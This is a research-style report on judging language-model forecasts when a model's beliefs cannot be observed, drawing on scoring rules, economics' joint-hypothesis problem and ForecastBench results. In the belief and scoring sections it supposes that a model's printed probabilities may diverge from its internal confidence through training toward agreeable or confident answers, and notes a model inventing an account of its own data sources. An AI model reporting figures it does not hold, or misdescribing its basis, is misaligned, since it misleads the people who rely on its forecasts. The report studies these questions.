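# Validating language model forecasts when the model's beliefs cannot be observed

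## What a forecast shows and why it is not the belief itself

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It splits a passage into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process until the answer is complete. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two stages of training. Developers first train the model to predict a large body of existing text, then adjust it so that its output is in some sense desirable.

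Ask a model how likely it is that inflation will exceed 3% next year, and it may answer "70%". This number is the model's *elicited probability*. To produce it, the model computes probabilities over possible replies. Suppose it gives "70%" a probability of 0.4, "65%" a probability of 0.3 and "80%" a probability of 0.2, with the remainder spread over other answers. A second run of the same question could then print "65%" although nothing in the model had changed, so the answer can't simply be read as a report of the model's confidence. The 0.4 is the probability that the model will print "70%", and it doesn't directly measure how likely inflation is to exceed 3%.

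An experiment at the Bank of England gives an idea of how large the effect can be. In *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answer a question about current inflation in place of the 2,111 people who took a British survey in November 2022. They varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token. The average answer was 10.83% at temperature zero and 9.11% at 1.5; above that setting the model often returned random strings. Only the temperature had changed, so the difference of 1.7 percentage points is hard to interpret as a change in the model's view of British prices. Neither average is obviously a better measure of what the model "thinks".

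### Two targets

How to judge a forecast depends on whose belief it is supposed to express. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) wanted the model's own belief. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, another OpenAI model, for its "best forecast" of US consumer price inflation in the current month and each of the next twelve, repeating the question every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025. The first reply gave 2.9% for May 2024 and 2.3% for May 2025. If the model has a belief about inflation, a question like this should elicit it, and the answer is good if it proves accurate.

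Anesti and colleagues studied the beliefs of British households, using a language model as a stand-in. They gave the model a *persona*, a description of a particular person to pretend to be, for instance a man aged 16 to 24 in the Midlands, upper-middle class, in work, earning more than £45,000 and renting a house. They added recent inflation rates for food, restaurants, energy and other goods, and asked how this person thought prices had changed.

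Whether a model's answer is accurate depends on whether it is giving its own estimate or answering as someone else. In the Bank of England (2026) household survey for May 2026, the median respondent put current inflation at 5%. The official rate was 2.8% in both April and May (Office for National Statistics [ONS], 2026). A model that gave 5% as its own estimate would have been 2.2 points too high, while a model that answered 2.8% in the role of a typical household would have been 2.2 points too low.

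Some economists want a model's forecasts to contain the same errors that people make. In a talk published by Chicago Booth, the economist Leland Bybee describes feeding newspaper headlines to a model and combining its answers into a monthly series of *generated expectations*, forecasts that stand in for what people expected. His stated aim is to avoid assuming that people make no systematic mistakes ("rational expectations"), so the series has to reproduce those mistakes, and accuracy alone would be of little use.

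The targets also differ in when a researcher can check the answer. *UK public's inflation expectations rise in November, Citi/YouGov survey shows* (Tabahriti and Milliken, 2026) reported a survey in which the British public expected 4.3% inflation over the following year. A researcher can compare a model's imitation of the public with that figure immediately, but has to wait until late 2027 to learn whether 4.3% was a good forecast.

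A single number can be close to both the survey answers and the official statistics. Anesti and colleagues obtained an average of 9.11% at a temperature of 1.5, which was 0.44 points above the real respondents' average and 0.19 points below the official inflation measure they used, 9.3%. Taken alone, it could be read as a fair imitation of households or as a fair estimate of inflation. Anesti and colleagues warn that in other cases the output will match the survey or the official statistics but not both, and that users then have to decide which they wanted.

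For either target, it matters what the model could already have read. A model's *training cutoff* is the date when its training data is supposed to end. The model has to forecast events after that date, but may simply be recalling earlier ones. Anesti and colleagues chose a model with a cutoff of September 2021 so that its training data could not include the British price surge of 2022. The cutoff is not always clear. Alam and colleagues found two for GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's announcement of the model in November 2023 gave April 2023, and a later overview page gave 1 December 2023, which is after the announcement.

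A model's explanation of its own forecast does not establish what the model believes. In the first reply that Alam and colleagues collected, the model attributed its figures to economic data available up to 13 May 2024 and listed sources such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the International Monetary Fund. Both published dates for the end of its training data are more than five months earlier. The prompt contained only one newer figure, 3.2% for January 2024. Alam and colleagues included it to show the format of the answer, but they cannot rule out that the model treated it as data. The model produced the explanation by the same text prediction as the forecast, so the explanation needs checking just as much.

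### What a model's belief could be

This report has so far referred to "the model's own belief", which may not exist. Whether it exists depends partly on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that even when the believer is a person.

*Interpretationism* has the weakest requirements for belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a version by the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman: a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The system doesn't need to be conscious or to store each belief in a particular place. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether this is the right theory of belief, but they build on it by positing a *latent belief*, an unobserved degree of confidence between 0 and 1 that would explain a model's answers and decisions together. They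 then test whether it predicts held-out answers. On this view, a model's answer of "70%" is one measurement of its belief, and that measurement can be wrong.

A stricter view holds that a belief is an internal state that plays a particular part in explaining what a system does. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) interprets the claim that models have credences (degrees of confidence) in this way. A model's credence would be the same kind of mental state as a person's and play the same explanatory part, although it would be realised in digital hardware rather than neurons. On this view, if models have no such states, every statement that ascribes a credence to a model is false or defective, even if the numbers turn out to be excellent forecasts.

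*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief: such states should generally be true, cohere with one another, occur across different subjects and guide what the system produces. Herrmann and Levinstein think it a live hypothesis that models have such states, since keeping track of what is true is useful in so many contexts. They also accept that the search may find none, in which case they think it would probably not be very useful to speak of beliefs. Internal representations and dispositions to act can be studied together, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) do in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*

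A model's forecast can differ from its belief, however. A model might contain a state that tracks the likelihood of an event, while its later training pushes the printed number towards something more cautious or more agreeable. That state would be a belief in the strict sense, or close to one, but a forecast of "70%" would be a poor guide to it.

Alternatively, talk of a model's beliefs may be only a figure of speech, as when people say that a chess program wants to castle. In *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further and argue that a model's words have no literal meaning, because literal meaning requires certain intentions that models cannot plausibly have. Yet they allow that people can still acquire true beliefs, even knowledge, from the output. A barometer is similarly useful for predicting rain, though it has no beliefs about the weather. Someone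 who doubts that models have beliefs can therefore still care whether a model's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time.

Others would rather not use the word "belief". Jessica's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a comic post on a statistics blog, imagines a speaker whose audience objects that models are just patterns of activation. The speaker tries "subjective distributions" and then "belief-like representation", but the audience resists each term. When the speaker resorts to "pseudo-probability vectors", the audience objects to "scoring rule" instead. The speaker's serious reply, made early on, is that it is not clear what people's beliefs are either. The beliefs that researchers obtain from people vary with the method of asking, and what people report does not always explain what they decide. Bybee starts from the same difficulty, that an economist cannot observe anyone's beliefs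 directly.

This seems a good answer to the complaint that nobody can observe a model's beliefs, since the same complaint would rule out most research on human beliefs. But it gives no positive reason to think that models have beliefs. It also doesn't address a worry one commenter raised under the post, that the word "belief" encourages people to treat a program as a person. Smolin and Wilder's narrow definition of the term partly addresses that worry, at least for readers who keep the definition in mind.

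Smolin and Wilder list the candidates for what would hold a model's beliefs: the underlying model, one running instance of it with its own conversation history, or the model while it plays a persona. If beliefs belong to personas, there is no contradiction when a simulated tenant in the Midlands "believes" that inflation is 5% and the same model, asked for its best estimate, gives 3%. But asking for the model's own view might then elicit only the view of another persona, the helpful assistant its developers trained it to present.

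### What a score rewards

The *Brier score* is a common measure of accuracy for forecasts of events that either happen or do not. It is the squared difference between the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the stated probability. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

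A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given 70% happen about 70% of the time, events given 20% happen about 20% of the time, and so on. Judging calibration takes many forecasts. If a single event given 70% doesn't happen, that proves very little, because a calibrated forecaster should see this about three times in ten.

Calibration alone also shows fairly little skill. If half of a set of events occur, a forecaster who says 50% each time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster splits the events into two equal groups and gives 90% to each event in one group and 10% to each event in the other. If the events occur at those rates, this forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a better score, 0.09, because the forecasts separate the likely events from the unlikely ones.

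The Brier score has a further property that seems to connect it with belief. Let p be the forecaster's real degree of confidence and r the probability the forecaster reports. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

Multiplying out gives p − 2pr + r², which equals (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on the report. The first is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest when the forecaster reports exactly what they believe. With p = 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for an honest 70%, 0.25 for an exaggerated 90%, and 0.30 for a claim of certainty. Scoring rules that reward honest reporting in this way are called *proper*, and some sensible-looking rules are not. If the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from an honest report and 0.30 from claiming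 certainty, so they would do best to exaggerate.

A good Brier score does not show that a forecast is sincere. The algebra concerns a forecaster who has a belief p and wants a good score, and for a language model both are assumptions. Suppose a model's latent belief in each of many events is 0.7, but it prints 90%, and 90% of the events happen. The printed forecasts score 0.09 on average, which is better than the 0.13 that sincere ones would have scored, because 90% is closer to how often the events happened.

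A character in Jessica's dialogue proposes describing the scoring rule in the prompt to give the model a motive to report its true belief. The speaker doubts that this would work, because models do not experience rewards as people do, but points out that models are trained with a scoring rule, the cross-entropy loss. It penalises a model more the less probability the model gave to the token that came next. This rule is also proper, but for a different prediction. It rewards the model for giving the right probability that the next words are "70%", given how people write, regardless of whether 70% is a good forecast about inflation. Later training towards desirable answers changes the incentive again. A developer could train a model directly on the Brier scores of its forecasts, which would make it easier to defend the assumption that the model reports its true beliefs, but this would still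 be an assumption about what the training had produced.

Nobody can observe p directly, so researchers compare the forecast with five things they can observe. For the earlier forecast of a 70% chance that inflation will exceed 3%, they can wait for the official figure, the *realised outcome*. If the forecast was meant to imitate people, they can compare it with a survey. They can ask the same model related questions, to which it should answer, for example, that there is a 30% chance that inflation will be 3% or less. They can offer it a decision, such as a bet on the event at 2:1 odds, which a forecaster at 70% who wants to win should accept. If they have access to the model's inner workings, they can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads information from its internal activity, to look for a degree of confidence that may or may not match the printed number.

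## The joint-hypothesis problem

Economists encountered this difficulty with share prices long before language models existed. They call a market *efficient* if its prices "fully reflect" all available information, but Fama (1970) pointed out in *Efficient Capital Markets* that this definition is too general to test. To judge whether a price reflects information properly, an economist needs a theory of the proper price, which in practice means a model of the returns that investors expect for holding a share. The result then depends on that model as well as on the market. Fama thought that a theory of efficient markets needed some assumption of this kind to have any empirical content.

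Early tests mostly assumed that expected returns stay the same over time. If so, nobody in an efficient market should be able to predict returns from past ones. Later work found that people could, at least over long periods. In a sequel to the earlier paper, also called *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1991) reported estimates that up to 40% of the variance of returns over two to ten years was predictable. Either the market was inefficient and prices had swung irrationally away from what the shares were worth, or expected returns varied because investors reasonably required higher returns at some times than at others, or both. Fama leaned towards the rational explanation, partly because the variation was common to shares and corporate bonds and moved plausibly with business conditions. But the tests had not established it, and Fama thought they probably never could. This is the *joint-hypothesis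 problem*. A test of a claim about beliefs also tests the assumptions that link beliefs to data, so a failure doesn't show whether the claim or one of the assumptions is wrong.

### Why a price does not reveal a belief

Suppose a claim pays $1 if there is a recession next year and nothing otherwise, and ignore interest. Investors will pay more for it if they think a recession is likelier. They will also pay more if they expect to need the money badly in a recession, when many of them may have lost jobs or savings. Economists call the worth of one extra dollar its *marginal utility*. In the standard theory of asset prices the two considerations multiply:

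price = probability of a recession × weight on a dollar received in a recession.

The weight is how much an extra dollar would be worth in the recession compared with a dollar today. If the claim costs $0.30, investors may think a recession is 30% likely and give the dollar a weight of 1, or they may think it is 20% likely with a weight of 1.5, or 15% likely with a weight of 2.

More prices don't necessarily help. A claim that pays $1 if there is *no* recession must cost $0.70, because the two claims together pay $1 for certain. Investors would pay that if they put the chance of no recession at 70% and used a weight of 1, or if they put it at 80% and used a weight of 0.875.

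A record of recessions does not settle the question either. Suppose recessions occur in 20% of comparable years. Investors may have overestimated the risk by ten percentage points, or they may have estimated it correctly and paid extra for money that would arrive when they needed it. An economist who concludes that investors were mistaken is also assuming that the weight is 1.

The economist John Cochrane proposed in 2017 that researchers tie either the probabilities or the marginal utility to observable data "in some rejectable way" (quoted in Bybee 2023, *The Ghost in the Machine*). For example, an economist might assume that marginal utility rises when people's consumption falls below its recent level. Consumption figures would then show when marginal utility should be high, and prices that moved differently would count against the theory. Without such a commitment, an economist can always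 decide after the event on a marginal utility that makes the probabilities look accurate, or on probabilities that make the marginal utility look normal.

### Assuming beliefs or asking about them

For decades the usual way to specify the probabilities was to assume *rational expectations*. Muth (1961) introduced the idea in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* and suggested that firms' expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. If the theory predicted prices much better than the firms did, someone who knew the theory could make money by trading on it or selling forecasts, and the opportunity should disappear as firms learned. Muth claimed that firms' expectations are centred on the right answer given the information available, not that firms predict perfectly, all expect the same thing or work through the economist's equations.

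For the recession claim, this assumption means that if recessions happen in 20% of comparable years, investors must have put the chance at 20%. The price of $0.30 then implies a weight of 1.5. This lets the economist measure investors' preferences without asking what they believed. But the economist cannot use this method to find out whether investors were systematically wrong, because it assumes they were not.

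Economists who give up the assumption often say they have entered a "wilderness", a word they take from Sims (1980). In *Macroeconomics and Reality*, however, Sims used the word for "disequilibrium economics", theories in which prices adjust slowly and supply need not equal demand. In these theories, a firm's hiring depends on how scarce workers are as well as on wages, so anything that affects workers may also affect firms, and economists lose one way to tell supply from demand. Bybee traces how later authors reworded the phrase until it referred to alternative theories of expectations.

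The new meaning fits the problem reasonably well, since there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. Chaudhry (2025), in slides discussing *The Ghost in the Machine*, gives the common complaint as "Without rational expectations, anything goes". Each departure from rational expectations adds free parameters, and only more data can constrain them.

Sims also discussed expectations, using coffee as an example. American tastes in coffee don't depend on the temperature in Brazil, so economists could treat a Brazilian frost as a change in supply alone. But Americans who read about the frost may stockpile coffee because they expect the price to rise, which changes demand as well. Rational expectations addresses this problem by requiring that the frost affect demand only through the best available forecast of the price. Sims doubted that this would work for most models, because the economist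 must also know a lot about how the relevant variables move over time.

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, raised the more basic objection that people forming expectations face the same problems of inference as economists do. A teenager deciding whether to go to college has to estimate how much a degree would raise their own earnings, and labour economists with far more data still disagree about the returns to schooling. Manski thought it "hopelessly optimistic" to suppose that people generally get such things right, even approximately. The alternative was to ask people what they expect. Since the early 1990s, surveys have increasingly asked respondents for the probabilities of events such as losing a job, becoming a victim of crime or dying, and economists can use the answers to check or replace their assumptions about beliefs.

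Surveys require the assumption that people report what they believe. Cochrane suggested that they might not. Someone who thinks a recession is 20% likely, but would be badly hurt by one, might answer "30%", a figure that combines the likelihood with the harm and is all they need for many decisions. Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2021) tested this in *Do survey expectations of stock returns reflect risk adjustments?*. If respondents adjusted their forecasts for risk in this way, the return they reported expecting on shares should equal the safe interest rate, because an investor whose adjusted return was higher would keep buying shares. Across surveys of private investors, professionals and chief financial officers, the expected return was between 1 and 5 percentage points above the yield on US government debt. The gap also tended to move with share prices relative to dividends, whereas the hypothesis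 allowed only random error.

This seems strong evidence against Cochrane's suggestion, at least for share returns. Adam and colleagues also tested for a milder slant towards bad outcomes, using rational expectations as the benchmark for an unslanted forecast. They found no such slant, since the forecasts were roughly right on average and erred about as often towards optimism as towards pessimism. But this test relied on the assumption that surveys were supposed to make unnecessary. Adam and colleagues also accept that weights which changed arbitrarily over time could reproduce any set of survey answers, so their tests exclude only particular distortions, though ones that economists have reason to take seriously.

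### A language model that is wrong too often

Fama, Muth and Manski wrote about people and markets, so applying the argument to a language model's forecasts extends their work. The argument needs little adjustment because the model's beliefs are as hidden as an investor's.

Suppose a model answers "70%" to 100 independent questions about future events, and 55 of the events happen. If each event really had a 70% chance, the expected number would be 70, with a standard error of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6. The gap of 15 is more than three standard errors. Chance alone would produce a count as low as 55 only about once in a thousand attempts, so something is wrong. But the calculation rejected several assumptions together:

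- The printed number expressed the model's latent belief. Perhaps the belief was 55%, and later training raised the printed figures because the people who rated the answers preferred confident ones.
- The belief was well formed. A model could report its belief faithfully and simply be overconfident.
- The model had the information that the researcher supposed. A forecast of 70% may have been sensible given what anyone knew in January, while the researcher believed that the training data ran until June.
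- The questions were a fair sample. If the researcher took them from news stories about deals and resignations that seemed imminent, the set might contain unusually many events that looked likely and then fell through.

Independence is also an assumption, and it could easily be wrong. Many questions written in the same month concern the same economy or the same election, so one surprise can decide many of them. If the outcomes of every pair of questions had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard error would rise from 4.6 to about 15. The 55 events would then be only one standard error below expectation, and the shortfall might be due to chance.

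A good result is ambiguous too. Suppose that 70 of the 100 events happen. The model may have had a well-founded belief of 70% in each. It may instead have repeated a 70% estimate from a crowd of forecasters, in which case the test measured the crowd's skill. The figure may also have been accurate but different from what the model believed, which a good Brier score cannot rule out. And if the events happened before the training data ended, the data may have included some of the outcomes (look-ahead bias).

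The same problem arises when forecasts are supposed to imitate people and are tested against a survey instead of outcomes. If a model's simulated households expect 3% inflation and real households say 5%, the model may have simulated households inaccurately. But the survey may have reached an unusual group, or the prompt may have left out the rise in food prices that most respondents had in mind. If both figures are 5%, the model may have reproduced how households form expectations, or it may have repeated a published survey from its training data.

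### Beliefs and preferences in choices

Observing a model's choices instead of its printed answers is not enough to identify its beliefs, because choices also depend on preferences. Decision theorists speak of *state-dependent utility* when the same payment is worth more in some circumstances than in others. Someone might pay up to $0.30 for a bet that returns $1 in a recession because they think a recession is 30% likely, or because they think it is less likely but would value the dollar more in a recession.

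Manski illustrates how far the confusion can go with the *ultimatum game*. One player, the proposer, offers to share a sum of money. If the other accepts, they divide it as proposed, and otherwise neither gets anything. In experiments proposers often offer half, and experimental economists took this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski considers two kinds of proposer. A selfish one wants as much money as possible, while a fair-minded one cares equally about both players' payoffs. Each might have any of three beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. With $100 to share, the best offers are:

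| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of half | $25 | $50 |
| Rises from zero to 100% as the offer rises from nothing to half | $50 | $50 |
| Rises from zero to 100% as the offer rises from nothing to the whole sum | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six combinations lead to an even split. For example, the selfish proposer in the bottom row thinks an offer of $30 has a 30% chance of being accepted. That offer would leave the proposer $70, so its expected gain is $21. An offer of $50 has the highest expected gain, $25. This proposer offers half out of greed and fear of rejection, but the offer alone is indistinguishable from one motivated by fairness.

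A wrong assumption about beliefs can also produce a wrong conclusion about preferences. Manski shows that if young people ignore their own ability when estimating what college would earn them, an economist who assumes that they take it into account may conclude that they don't care about earnings. Published studies of schooling had made quite different assumptions on this point and had no data on what students expected.

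Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) extend the problem to language models in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Suppose a medical model fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat questions as a burden on the patient. A developer needs to know which, because more accurate probabilities would fix only the overconfidence. In experiments with people, researchers usually assume that participants prefer more money to less and pay them accordingly. Yamin and colleagues think a comparable assumption is hard to justify for a model, and point out that offering a model a credible reward in a simulation is difficult.

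Researchers still have to assume something about preferences. A model that orders a test for every patient over 65 may believe that older patients are more often ill, or it may just prefer to test them. If preferences can depend on a patient's details, any behaviour is rational even for a model with no beliefs about illness, because a researcher can say that it preferred whatever it did. Yamin and colleagues therefore let preferences depend only on the action and on whether the patient is actually ill. They concede that no observation could distinguish the two explanations of the testing rule, and choose to treat whatever carries information about illness as part of the belief. This is a reasonable convention, and researchers who adopt it can still test the model without specifying what it wants.

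Smolin and Wilder look for a single latent belief behind 16 of a model's responses to each case. For a similar reason, they have to restrict how that belief can relate to the responses. Without a restriction, one number could account for all of them. For example, the digits of 0.0110100... could record a list of yes-or-no decisions, one digit for each. Such a number would fit the responses perfectly but would be meaningless as a belief. Their model therefore requires that a higher degree of belief make the corresponding action more likely, so that some patterns of behaviour would count against it.

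These approaches assume that the model is at least roughly rational. Without that assumption, the problem is harder. A chess player who loses every game may be a weak player trying to win or a brilliant one trying to lose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that preferring the simpler explanation is not enough to decide between such accounts. The theory that an agent wants to do exactly what it does is very simple, and it fits every agent. To say that the player made mistakes, an observer must assume something about what players normally want, and there is less agreement about what a language model would normally want.

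### Tests that rest on different assumptions

Testing is still useful despite this problem. Fama argued in 1991 that work on market efficiency had taught economists a great deal about how returns behave, and that they largely agreed on the facts even when they disagreed about what the facts implied for efficiency. Campbell (2014) called the joint-hypothesis problem "as much an opportunity as a problem". In the example of 55 events in 100, someone who only wants to use the forecasts can start reading the model's "70%" as 55% on similar questions without knowing the cause of the error. The correction may stop working if the cause changes. For instance, if the model lacked recent information, a version with newer training data might not need the correction.

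A researcher who wants to know what the model believes can run further tests, because the competing explanations predict different results. If the model's information was out of date, its forecasts should improve when the prompt includes recent news. If the choice of questions was responsible, questions from another source should give a different result. If the model chooses among bets as though the events were 55% likely, that suggests its stated probabilities don't match its beliefs. Like the original test, the betting test relies on a further assumption, in this case that the model is trying to win its bets, so it can fail for a different reason.

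It also helps to choose tests in which the doubtful assumption hardly matters. For this reason, Fama thought *event studies*, which examine how share prices respond to an announcement, gave the most direct evidence on efficiency. A share with an expected return of 10% a year should gain about 0.04% on an average trading day. If it jumps by 5% on news of a takeover, it makes little difference whether the right annual figure was 8% or 12%. A researcher can run a similar test on a language model by rewording a question without changing its meaning. If the average answer over many runs moves from 70% to 50%, missing information cannot explain the change, because the model had the same information both times.

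For each main comparison, the table below lists what a researcher has to assume and how a model could do well without the belief the comparison was meant to reveal.

| Evidence | What the researcher must assume | How a model could do well anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the forecast | The printed number expresses the belief; the model had the supposed information; the questions are a fair sample and largely independent | It repeats a crowd's forecast |
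| Events before the test | All of the above, and the model has not seen the outcomes | It remembers what happened |
| Survey averages | Respondents reported what they believed; they represent the population; the prompt reflects what they knew | It remembers published survey results |
| Answers of particular people | The description includes what shaped that person's view | It gives the typical answer for the group |
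| The model's other answers | The questions concern the same event, and the model interprets them that way | It does arithmetic on a number it has already printed |
| The model's decisions | Its preferences are known, or at least do not vary with the details of the case | It follows a fixed rule that happens to track the event |
| Internal activity | The probe finds something that the model uses | The probe finds a pattern that merely accompanies true statements |

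Agreement between two tests is stronger evidence when they share fewer assumptions. Training that made a model more cautious could lower the probabilities it states and also make it decline bets. The stated probabilities and the bets would agree, but both could understate the latent belief. A probe might avoid this distortion, since it doesn't rely on what the model states or chooses. But as Yamin and colleagues point out, many probes learn from examples labelled by a researcher, so some of what a probe appears to find in the model may have come from the labels.

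## Scoring forecasts against events that happen later

The surest way to ensure that a model has not seen an outcome is to ask about an event that has not happened yet. A researcher writes a question with a deadline and a rule for settling the answer, collects the forecasts, and stores them where nobody can change them. When the answer becomes known, the question *resolves* and the researcher scores the forecasts. A good score cannot come from memory of the outcome, though it may still come from a source other than the model's own judgement.

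The drawback is that a forecast about next year takes a year to check, and developers may release several new models in the meantime. Many researchers therefore use events that are already over, at the risk of leaking the outcomes to the model. Halawi and colleagues did this in 2024 with questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the training data of newer models soon extended past those dates, so the questions could no longer test those models' ability to forecast.

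### ForecastBench

Karger and colleagues built ForecastBench so that its questions never go out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, publishes a new set every two weeks. By autumn 2025 each set had 500 questions. Half are *market questions*, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, which the organisers take from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from regularly updated records of armed conflict, share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia pages. One from September 2025 was whether a Federal Reserve estimate of expected inflation would be higher a year later. Forecasters make one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, where the deadlines range from a week to ten years away.

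The organisers compute the average Brier score for each of the two kinds of question and then average those two scores. In the original design, they scored market questions that were still open against the crowd's latest estimate, so a forecaster could score well for a while just by agreeing with the crowd.

To compare the models with people, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public and 39 *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record on geopolitical questions. Each person received 20 questions from a random set of 200. The superforecasters had nine days, and about halfway through they could read one another's reasoning and discuss it. Their median forecast scored 0.096, and the public's scored 0.121. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 when its prompt included the crowd's estimates for market questions. Without those estimates, no model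 did better than 0.136.

The human forecasts date from July 2024, and models have improved since. In autumn 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported a score of 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the organisers had begun to adjust scores for question difficulty. They needed to adjust them because GPT-4.5 was released in February 2025 and had answered none of the superforecasters' questions. The organisers could compare the two only through other models whose questions overlapped with both.

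Since early 2026 the leaderboard has shown the *Brier Index*, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Perfect foresight gives 100 and always answering 50% gives 50. When they introduced the index, the superforecasters had 70.6 and the best models 67.9. They also described it as strictly proper, like the Brier score, but a reader noticed that it isn't. On a single question the index depends on the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, which rewards giving a more extreme probability than one believes. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction and replied that the ranking is unaffected, which is true because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

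By July 2026 the gap between language models and superforecasters had almost closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, so chance would often produce a gap at least that large between two equally accurate forecasters. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove that the accuracy is equal, and the institute calls parity likely rather than certain.

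The human forecasts in this comparison are also two years old. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the Forecasting Research Institute was comparing improving models with a human baseline that stayed fixed. The institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Metaculus runs contests that provide more recent human forecasts. From January to April 2026, it compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions, hiding the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. The bots finished 1.25 points behind on a scale where zero is a tie, compared with 20.03 points behind in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put the gap at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance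 (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In November *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concluded that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, though the Metaculus team results are better evidence that they equal people than that they beat them.

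### Calibration and information

An average score does not show what a forecaster is good at. If a researcher groups the forecasts by the probability stated, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

The *calibration error* is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. *Resolution* (the term is unrelated to a question resolving) is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. It is large when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. *Uncertainty* is b(1 − b), where b is the overall frequency, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

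The formula follows from the same algebra that showed why the Brier score rewards honesty. In a group where events happen with frequency o, the average Brier score for a forecast of f is (f − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaged over all the groups, the first term is the calibration error and the second is b(1 − b) minus the resolution, where b is the overall frequency of events.

Suppose three forecasters answer the same 100 questions, and 20 of the events happen:

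| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for all 100 events | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 80% for 20 events, of which 16 happen; 5% for the other 80, of which 4 happen | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 100% for the same 20 events; 0% for the other 80 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The forecasters in the first two rows are both perfectly calibrated, but one of them gives every event the same 20% chance, which is the base rate. The other separates the events into two groups and has a resolution of 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.2)² = 0.09, which cuts the Brier score by more than half. The forecaster in the bottom row separates the same two groups but gives them chances of 100% and 0%. This overconfidence raises the Brier score by only 0.01 compared with the calibrated forecasts for the same groups. Anyone with a record of these forecasts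 and their outcomes could correct the overconfidence by reading 100% as 80% and 0% as 5%. Relabelling can't make the forecast of 20% for every event more informative, because it doesn't distinguish between events.

Resolution is therefore the better sign that a forecaster knows something about the particular events. Calibration alone can even favour the less useful forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a papal election. One forecaster gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. One in five of the 10% forecasts comes true, so the second forecaster is worse calibrated despite having narrowed the field. The second forecaster does have the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099, where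 lower is better.

The uncertainty term makes it hard to compare scores from different sets of questions. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, note that Brier score decompositions generally suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, and do not carry over easily to contests with mixed topics and unequal weights. In a mixed set, the average depends mostly on questions that are close to a toss-up. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 toss-ups and 50 rare events, each with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly and says 50% on the toss-ups scores 0.125. A forecaster who has no insight into the rare events but improves their average score on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10 overall, which is better, even if the rare events are more important ones such as wars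 and pandemics.

### Why related questions count for less

A set of questions usually contains less evidence than its size suggests, because the outcomes tend to be correlated. With a correlation of r between each pair, n questions are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

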